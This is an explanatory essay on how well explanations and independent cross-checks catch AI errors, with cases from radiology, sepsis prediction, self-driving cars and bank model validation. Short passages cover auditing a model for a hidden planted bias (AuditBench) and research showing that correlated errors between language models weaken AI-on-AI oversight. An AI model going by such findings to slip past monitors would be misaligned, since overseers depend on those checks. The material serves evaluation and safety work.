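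Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Some of the 7.2-point gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were still more accurate after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But when the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this also removed the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

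Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of diagnoses. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time when it came with little or no reasoning. With the list, they adopted a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. Compared with a bare diagnosis, the reasoning seems to have made radiologists more willing to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. They also followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time even when the reasoning behind them was wrong.

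Patients would benefit from this as long as GPT-4 was usually right. But many studies can't show whether explanations improve judgement or only increase agreement with the model. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, found that explanations helped, but it tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so someone who agreed with everything would get a perfect score.

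### Why a good explanation can make matters worse

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Both can happen without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

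An explanation can add to over-reliance because people rarely have time to check it. A doctor who can't easily tell whether the reasons are sound may trust the diagnosis more simply because it comes with reasons. That is often sensible, as CORA's citations show, but it fails when a wrong answer comes with reasons that look just as good. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that fluent language makes advice more credible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that the studies it found hadn't directly tested whether fluent language makes over-reliance more common.

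Whether persuasive advice helps depends on how often the model is right. Suppose that in every 100 cases, there are 20 where the model is right and the doctor is wrong, and 5 where the doctor is right and the model is wrong. With the rates from the CORA study, advice that seems to have a supporting source would produce about 12 more correct answers overall, and advice that doesn't would produce about 6 more. If the hospital then changes its scanners and the model is right in only 10 of these disagreements and the doctor in 20, the advice that seems supported would produce about 5 fewer correct answers, while the other advice would still add about 2. This is only an illustration, because the CORA rates come from small groups that may differ in other ways, but it shows how an explanation that helped in a trial could do harm after a distribution shift.

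*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If a model marks a suspected fracture, a radiologist can quickly check it by looking at the bone, but a map that highlights half a lung doesn't offer a quick check. Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. CORA's physicians all committed to an answer first, and many still abandoned a correct one.

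### Why developers may succeed where doctors fail

The heat maps did not protect clinicians from the biased pneumonia model, but they could have helped its developer find the bias. Each clinician saw only three cases with biased predictions and had to diagnose the patient in each. A developer could review heat maps from several hundred X-rays, notice that the model kept responding to bone, and then compare its estimates for patients just below and just above age 80.

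A developer also needs to find a fault only once, because repairing it protects every patient, while doctors have to catch it every time. In AuditBench, the investigator with ordinary chat recognised the bias against AI laws in one run out of 16. At that rate, 50 independent runs would have about a 96% chance of finding it at least once. They would also produce up to 500 guesses to test, nearly all of them wrong. A developer can test them with matched inputs, but a doctor can't do that while a patient is waiting.

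However, more attempts don't help if every inspector misses the same errors. Adebayo and colleagues' study should concern developers because it tested the kind of inspection they do. People who hadn't been warned that a model was faulty didn't reject it after looking at explanations of it. Inspectors therefore need some other reason to suspect a fault, such as something in the training data or the design documents. The experiments give auditors good reason to ask for those records and for the freedom to change inputs and observe the results. They give less support to requiring a full account of a model's internal steps before release. Reading the internals sometimes gave AuditBench's investigator a lead it would otherwise have missed, which is a reason to grant that access, but the investigator still had to question the model to check the lead.

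## How much assurance does agreement between independent systems add?

Auditors who can't follow a model's internal steps can still compare its answers with those of a separately built system. If two companies have each trained a model to read chest X-rays, and both models flag fluid around a patient's lung, a doctor has more reason to believe the finding than if only one had flagged it. Advocates of validation value this cross-check because it requires no explanation from either model. How much assurance it adds depends on how often both systems are wrong about the same case.

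Cross-validation is a statistical method for estimating the accuracy of one model, and it differs from an independent cross-check. In a common version, a developer splits a dataset into five parts, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every part has served as the test. This involves no second system, and the training and test data come from the same dataset. The pneumonia detector that could recognise hospitals would probably have done well in all five tests, because each part would have contained films from both hospitals.

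### What a second system is worth

Suppose two systems are each wrong on a fraction p of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on p² of cases. If they always err on the same cases, both are wrong on p of them, which is p − p², or p(1 − p), more than independence predicts. The correlation r is the share of this possible excess that actually occurs. It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones, so

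both wrong = p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two systems are each wrong once in 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same case about once in a million. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 cases. A developer who ignored that correlation would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about 100.

Dividing the formula by p gives p + r(1 − p), the chance that the second system is wrong when the first one is. When errors are rare, this is close to r. If the two systems' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the second system misses about a tenth of the first system's errors, however rare those errors are.

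With less accurate systems, the effect is easier to see. The table shows 1,000 yes-or-no questions for two systems that are each 90% accurate.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Systems disagree | 180 | 90 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 98.8% | 94.0% |

The correlated systems agree on 91% of questions and the independent ones on 82%, so anyone who judged a pair by how often it agreed would choose the worse pair. One system alone is right 90% of the time. When a correlated partner gives the same answer, that rises by only four percentage points, to 94%.

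When the systems disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Because they are equally accurate, each is right in half of these cases, so the disagreement doesn't show which to believe. Somebody has to decide, perhaps with another test. If the errors were independent, a perfect reviewer would have 180 cases to examine, and 10 errors would remain. With the correlated systems, the reviewer would have 90 cases to examine, but 55 errors would remain. If nobody reviews the disagreements and the first system's answer always stands, all 100 of its errors remain, just as they would without the second system.

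### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced this problem long before they used machine learning in critical equipment. To guard against programming mistakes, some had separate teams write the same program, ran the versions side by side and compared the outputs. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Advocates of this method, called N-version programming, assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

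Researchers had 27 students at two American universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether an anti-missile system should launch. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

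Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases.

Even a modest correlation between two programs' failures can make them fail together far more often than chance would predict. One program from the University of Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. That is about 150 times as often as chance would produce, although the correlation between their failures is only 0.22. Another Virginia program failed only 71 times, and two of the Irvine programs both failed in all 71 cases. Comparing outputs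 might still have revealed some of these joint failures, since programs that fail on the same input can give different wrong outputs.

Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. A program could test whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment. They cautioned that they had studied one small program and that most of the students had little professional experience. They advised against relying on the method where a failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence.

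Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. Some inputs are harder than others. They measured an input's difficulty by the proportion of all possible programmers whose programs would fail on it. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

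both wrong = p² + variance of the difficulty

The variance replaces r × p(1 − p) in the earlier formula, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose every model reads the same 99% of X-rays correctly, and a tenth of models fail on each of the remaining 1%, perhaps because the heart hides the fluid. The average model is then wrong on one X-ray in 1,000. Two models picked at random are both wrong on 1% × 10% × 10% of X-rays, or one in 10,000, the same as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.1. This can happen even if the models share no code, data or staff.

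Difficult inputs also reduce the benefit of adding more systems. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program failed about twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. With the variation in difficulty they assumed, reaching that level would take 17 programs. If more than half of all programmers would get a particular input wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input.

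Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are language models that write and test programs. Forty-eight of their 69 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. The researchers traced many of these shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

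Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. This is a worthwhile gain for little extra cost, but if the programs had failed independently at the same rates, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar shortfall in short programs written by 12 models. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%.

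### Do language models make the same mistakes?

When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong but disagree, and comparing them still reveals a problem. Researchers therefore also measure how often wrong answers match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. Picking wrong answers at random would have given 33% and 13%. Some of the excess is unsurprising, because a few wrong options are more tempting than the rest.

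The same pattern appears in answers to professional questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A trader who consulted all three models would learn little more than by consulting one.

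Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models were more likely to share their mistakes, even after allowing for whether they came from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with 130 models. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers adjusted for this:

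similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the yes-or-no example, independent systems agree on 82% of questions. If two systems agree on 91%, they have 9 of the 18 possible percentage points of agreement above that level, so their similarity is 9/18, or 0.5, the same as the correlation. The full version also accounts for the probability each model assigns to each answer. Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

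Newer models seem to follow it too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with a known preferred answer.

| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models with public parameters | 66% | 0.20 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 88.2% |
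| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 93.3% |
| The five small models, the three Gemini models and the other three | 78% | 0.19 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the formula, when two judges with these models' average accuracy and correlation agree, they are right about 95% of the time, compared with about 99% for independent judges. The small models made many more mistakes than the other six judges, but their mistakes were different, and adding them raised the accuracy of the vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 still did better without the other judges, at 93.3%, so a useful checker has to be accurate as well as different.

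Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. Suppose that two models each get 6% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently, and that the answer key is wrong on 2%. On most of the questions where the key is wrong, both models answer correctly and are both marked wrong. Their measured correlation would be about 0.21, although their real errors are unrelated. By the same arithmetic, a key with about 5% of its answers wrong could account for all of the 0.56. This matters most for the best models, because they make few real errors, so the false ones are a larger share of their measured errors.

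Some smaller studies found exceptions to the trend. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that Claude and Gemini, the two best performers on its 62 tasks, had an error correlation of 0.12, while a cluster of weaker models averaged 0.90. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tested models on common-sense questions, found the most similar failures among weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the others. However, it divided the number of failures two models shared by the total number of distinct failures between them, which makes weak models look more alike. Two independent models that each fail half the time would share a third of their failures, while two that each fail a tenth of the time would share only about 5%.

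The results suggest that capable models tend to share mistakes, but not that they always do. They also come mostly from written questions, so they don't show how correlated the errors of two driving systems or two X-ray models are. Anyone who plans to use one system to check another has to measure that correlation for the pair on the task it will do.

Adding more models of the same kind has a limit. If k models have an average error correlation of r, their combined votes carry about as much information as

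k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independence predicts 99.99%. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion.

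### How can anyone tell whether two systems are independent?

When two systems agree, a doctor gains confidence in the answer but doesn't learn the reason for it, and both systems can share a bad reason. The pneumonia project's rule-learning program and its logistic regression were very different kinds of model, but both learned the asthma rule from the same records. A hospital that compared them might have taken their agreement as evidence that it was safe to send asthmatic patients home.

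To foresee errors that two systems might share, a reviewer needs to know something about how each system works and how its developers built it. If two X-ray models learned from the same hospital's films, they may have learned the same shortcut. If two driving systems depend on the same map, an error in it may mislead both. A reviewer can often find such links in training records and design documents, without tracing a model's internal steps.

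Knowing who developed two systems is not enough to tell whether their errors are independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, on estimation questions, errors were no more alike within a model family than between families. Kim and colleagues did find slightly more similar mistakes among models from the same company. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, between which they knew of no public link, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong.

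The best reply to this argument is that testers can measure correlation from outcomes alone. They run both systems on the same cases, compare their answers with trusted answers and count the joint errors. Knight and Leveson established that their programs' failures were correlated without first examining the code. In the yes-or-no example, 1,000 cases would be plenty, since testers would expect 10 joint errors if the systems were independent and 55 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples in this way. For common errors, such a test is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion about whether two systems ought to be independent.

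The correct answers used to score a test must come from a source other than the systems being tested. Developers often save money by having one language model mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that this makes weaker models look more accurate than they are, because the marker marks as correct the wrong answers it would have given itself.

Rare failures are much harder to measure, for the same reason as in a single system. Take the two systems that are each wrong once in 1,000 cases, with a correlation of 0.1. In 10,000 test cases, each would be wrong about ten times, and they would be wrong together about once. More than a third of the time, a tester would see no joint failures and could easily conclude that the systems were independent. The tester would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint failure.

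Showing that both systems fail together no more than once in a million cases would take about three million cases without a joint failure. A single system would need as many to show the same failure rate, so adding the second system does not shorten the testing. The tester could instead multiply the two systems' error rates, but that assumes the systems fail independently, which is what the tester was trying to establish. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify this assumption for software that must be extremely reliable.

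A measured correlation can also change with conditions. If the variation in difficulty comes from a few hard inputs, a test set that leaves them out will make the systems look more independent than they are. For example, two driving systems might make unrelated mistakes in sunshine but fail together in snow. Testing can also make systems more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If two teams repair their systems using the same test cases, the faults left in both are likely to be ones those cases can't reveal.

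When two systems give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody yet knows the right answer or how closely the systems' errors are correlated. If they disagree on 9% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 9%. A developer can therefore run both systems on millions of unlabelled X-rays or recorded drives and have people examine only the cases where they differ. This can uncover faults that nobody suspected, with relatively little human review. But it can't find a fault that leads both systems to the same wrong answer, so the developer also needs to check a sample of the cases where they agree.

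## How do the three fields check one system with another?

Breast screening relied on independent cross-checks long before computers could read X-rays. In many countries, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and each decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, other readers or a panel make the final decision, a step called arbitration. A model can now replace one of the two radiologists, and researchers have measured the results in tens of thousands of women.

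### Mammograms with one human reader or two

Hospitals can add a model to double reading in several ways. The model can replace the second reader, or read after both radiologists and flag cases they passed. In triage, it can sort the films so that only the most suspicious get two human readers.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to triage or to ordinary double reading. In the triage group, software called Transpara scored each woman's films from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read films that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. The trial's latest paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported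 mammography screening* (*Lancet*, 2026), adds the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

| Outcome | Triage with AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
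| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With triage, screening found 76 more cancers with almost no change in false positives, and radiologists did 44% less reading. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but chance could explain that, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept any increase below 20%. The trial therefore shows that triage is unlikely to be much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

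Randomly assigned groups of this size should develop nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors knew of 420 in the triage group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, so triage found them early. Others might never have harmed the woman, and longer follow-up would help to show how many. The detection rates of 80.5% and 73.8% have the same weakness, since they count only the cancers known so far.

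MASAI is strong evidence for the validation side, because nobody had to explain how Transpara scored a film. But it tested a way of dividing work more than an independent cross-check. The radiologists saw the software's marks, and they averaged only 1.15 readings per woman, so most films had one human reader instead of two. The result also applies to only one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version MASAI used, but did no better on interval cancers. Installing the update therefore changes which films get two readers.

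Using a model as the second reader keeps the two opinions more separate, but leaves people with more disagreements to settle. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, applied a Google model to past mammograms from about 45,600 women at two London centres, and 22 readers arbitrated the disputed cases. Accuracy after arbitration was about the same as with two human readers, and the number of human readings, excluding arbitrations, halved. But at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158.

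Arbitration also removed most of the model's advantage. Before arbitration, a radiologist or the model had flagged 32.4% of the women whose cancer appeared between screenings, while at least one of two radiologists had flagged 15.4%. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%. The arbiters overruled the model on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They also correctly overruled it on 2,307 women who did not, so always deferring to the model would have been a bad policy.

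Researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of these, the model had marked the wrong place, which gave the arbiters good reason to doubt it. In 24, it had marked the cancer and nothing else. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may not have been able to see why the model recommended a recall, and that better explanations might help, although they didn't test this.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the most independent arrangement, in which radiologists in north-east Scotland didn't see the model's results until they had finished their own readings. Among 10,889 women, the model flagged 1,345 whom the radiologists had not recalled. A further review of these cases led to 55 recalls, which found 11 cancers on top of the 106 that ordinary double reading had found.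 That is about 122 reviews for each extra cancer, but most reviews took no more than 30 seconds. Some of the researchers worked for the model's developer, though the team kept the analysis separate from the company.

### Testing a sepsis model from outside

A hospital can also check a model without running a second one, by comparing the model's outputs with answers that researchers determine themselves. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) at Michigan Medicine did this in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals were using. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Epic Systems, the medical records company that developed the model, had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital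 stays.

Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843, about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an early warning could have helped most.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap between the two results. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the start of each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and left out alerts that came after a clinician had already acted. When Michigan researchers later counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognised the sepsis, the model's AUC was 0.47,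 slightly worse than guessing. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the researchers think the model may have been picking up signs in the records that doctors already suspected sepsis.

The team found the weakness without seeing inside the model, which advocates of validation can fairly claim as a success, but hundreds of hospitals had already installed the software. The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can read if its owner lets them, and its inputs included antibiotics. A reviewer who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs could have asked before release whether the model was predicting sepsis or its treatment.

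A model that ranks patients poorly may still prompt busy staff to act. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients received antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital when their physicians saw the model's alerts. A hospital therefore needs to measure both how accurate the alerts are and what staff do with them.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital group can retrain it on its own records. It also uses an international clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which Epic said did not exist when it developed the first model, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits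 in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Catching 60% of cases required an alert score of 14 at one site and 37 at another. At those settings, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran the new version without showing clinicians the scores, before considering whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. The AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, which doctors often do when they suspect sepsis. The new version may therefore still rely partly on doctors' suspicions, though the study of four health systems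 found only a small fall in a similar test.

By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

### A planner and a checker

A car has to resolve a disagreement between two systems before it reaches the obstacle. One common arrangement pairs a complex planner with a simpler checker. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. It works in four steps:

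1. The planner, which may be an end-to-end model, proposes a path for the next few seconds.
2. The checker tests the path against written rules, for example that it must not hit anything or leave the road.
3. If the path passes, the car follows it.
4. If the path fails, a simpler controller takes over and usually slows or stops the car.

It is easier to judge a path than to find a good one, so engineers can keep the checker small enough to analyse fully. A well-known set of rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published in 2017. One rule sets the smallest safe gap behind another car:

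gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, w is the speed of the car ahead, and t is the time the rear car takes to respond. During that time it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or more, while the car ahead brakes at no more than c. Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres a second (about 45 mph), t is half a second, and a, b and c are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If b, the rear car's minimum braking rate, is 6 instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 22 metres.

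Engineers can prove that a car keeping this gap won't hit the one ahead if the assumptions hold. They also have to think of every relevant danger. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that a checker that tests only for collisions would approve a path needing more grip than the tyres have. Such a checker would also approve a path that passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone.

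A bigger difficulty is where the checker gets its information. At Tempe, Uber's software often predicted that the woman crossing the road would stay still. A checker that used the same predictions could have approved the same paths. But a checker with its own perception system is no longer simple. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that the classic design is therefore a poor fit for cars. It proposes that the main controller submit evidence to justify each action, such as laser readings that show a clear lane, for a small program to verify before the car acts. The researchers tried this on a race car, in conditions very different from city traffic.

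*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a driving model's path matches the model's own written description of what it is about to do. This check could catch the mismatches found in models such as Alpamayo, but it would pass a dangerous plan that matched its description.

Waymo also checks its planner. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a separate layer in the car that verifies the paths the driving model generates. Waymo (2026) adds that this layer is itself AI-based, unlike the small, provable checker of the classic design. The company argues that relying on one end-to-end model risks failures nobody can explain. It has a commercial interest in that argument, because such models might let newer rivals reach the road faster, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Independent researchers have confirmed that Waymo's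 cars crash less often than human drivers, but the crash record covers the whole car, so it doesn't show how many crashes the layer prevented.

### Separate cameras, radar and lidar

A planner and a checker can make the same mistake if they use the same sensors. Mobileye tries to avoid this with two separate perception systems, an approach it calls True Redundancy. One system uses only cameras. The other uses radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each builds its own complete picture of the traffic, and Mobileye aims to make either one able to support driving on its own. Other developers often feed all their sensors into one model, which can combine weak clues from each but leaves no separate result to check against.

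Mobileye claims that this makes safety easier to demonstrate, but the claim depends on how independent the two systems' errors are. If each system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, a correlation of 0.1 between their errors makes joint failures about a thousand times as common as they would be if the errors were independent.

The sensors' errors should be partly independent for physical reasons. Low sun can dazzle a camera but not a radar. But heavy snow can interfere with cameras and lidar at once, and none of the sensors can reliably detect a child behind a parked van. No outside body seems to have published data on how often Mobileye's two systems fail together, so the claim is still the company's own.

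The car also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose each system misses 1% of obstacles and raises a false alarm on 1% of clear stretches, with independent errors. If the car brakes when either system reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01% of obstacles but brakes needlessly on about 2% of clear stretches. If it brakes only when both report one, it misses about 2% of obstacles but brakes needlessly on only 0.01% of clear stretches. Mobileye has since described a design with three systems, in which a "guardian" checks whether the primary system's output is valid and the car uses a fallback system if it isn't. An error by any one of the three does no harm in this design, though two errors at once may.

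### When the veto is wrong

False alarms matter because a car checks its path so often. If a checker tests ten paths a second and wrongly rejects one safe path in a million, each car will brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, will brake needlessly about 360 times a day. If the planner proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 hours, the checkers across the fleet will have only about one to stop each day.

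Needless braking can injure a passenger or cause a rear-end crash. Developers can reduce it by making the checker wait for several failed tests in a row, but waiting uses up time the car may need to stop, as Uber's one-second pause did. The fallback itself may also be dangerous. Cruise's taxi dragged the woman in San Francisco while pulling over, a manoeuvre intended to make the scene safer.

Developers who worry about conflicting commands may switch the second system off. Uber's Volvo came with Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The NTSB reported that Volvo later simulated the Tempe crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself, but they suggest that an independent system already in the car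 might have saved her life.

### Challenger models and separate validators

Trading firms use a version of the planner and checker in which a simple program blocks any order that exceeds a hard limit, whatever strategy produced it. To check a model's decisions, a bank may run a challenger model beside the main one. Both receive the same inputs, but the bank acts only on the main model's output and records the challenger's. After some months, staff compare both sets of outputs with what happened.

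This works well for a model that forecasts losses on investments the bank already holds, because the bank sees the losses whichever model was right. It works less well for lending, because a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. A challenger that trades only on paper has the same weakness as a backtest, because its imaginary orders don't move prices.

Banks also have a separate team validate a model before use. The validators recalculate its results, question its assumptions and try alternatives, and they can restrict the model or reject it. They usually have full access to the code and data, but they work for the same bank as the developers.

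One of the best-documented failures of such a team happened at JPMorgan. In January 2012, an investment office at the bank adopted a new model of how much its portfolio might lose on a bad day. The new model's figure was roughly half that of the old model, which had been showing that the office was over its limit. A separate review group approved the change. The bank's own task force later found that the reviewers had done little backtesting, and that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halves the result. The office's trades lost about $6 billion that year, although the model was only one of the causes.

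The old model had in effect been a challenger, and the gap between its results and the new model's was a useful warning. But the traders wanted the lower number, and the reviewers accepted the developers' view that the old model was too cautious.

Outsiders find errors that banks have missed or tolerated. In 2021 the European Central Bank finished a review of the models that 65 large banks used to calculate their risks. The banks were supposed to have validated these models themselves, but the inspectors recorded more than 5,000 shortcomings. The corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital they need, by about 12%. Many of the shortcomings may have been minor. Neither case shows what share of errors a challenger or a validation team normally catches, and finance seems to have no equivalent of the MASAI trial.

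### Separation, speed and timing

| Check | How separate is it? | Who settles a disagreement, and how quickly? | When does it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as second mammogram reader | Separate reader, same films | Radiologists, in minutes | After release, before each recall |
| Outside test of the sepsis model | Separate staff and definition of sepsis | Each hospital, over months or years | After release |
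| Planner and checker | Separate software, often the same sensors | Software, in a fraction of a second | After release, on every path |
| Cameras against radar and lidar | Separate sensors, same developer | Software, in a fraction of a second | After release, throughout each drive |
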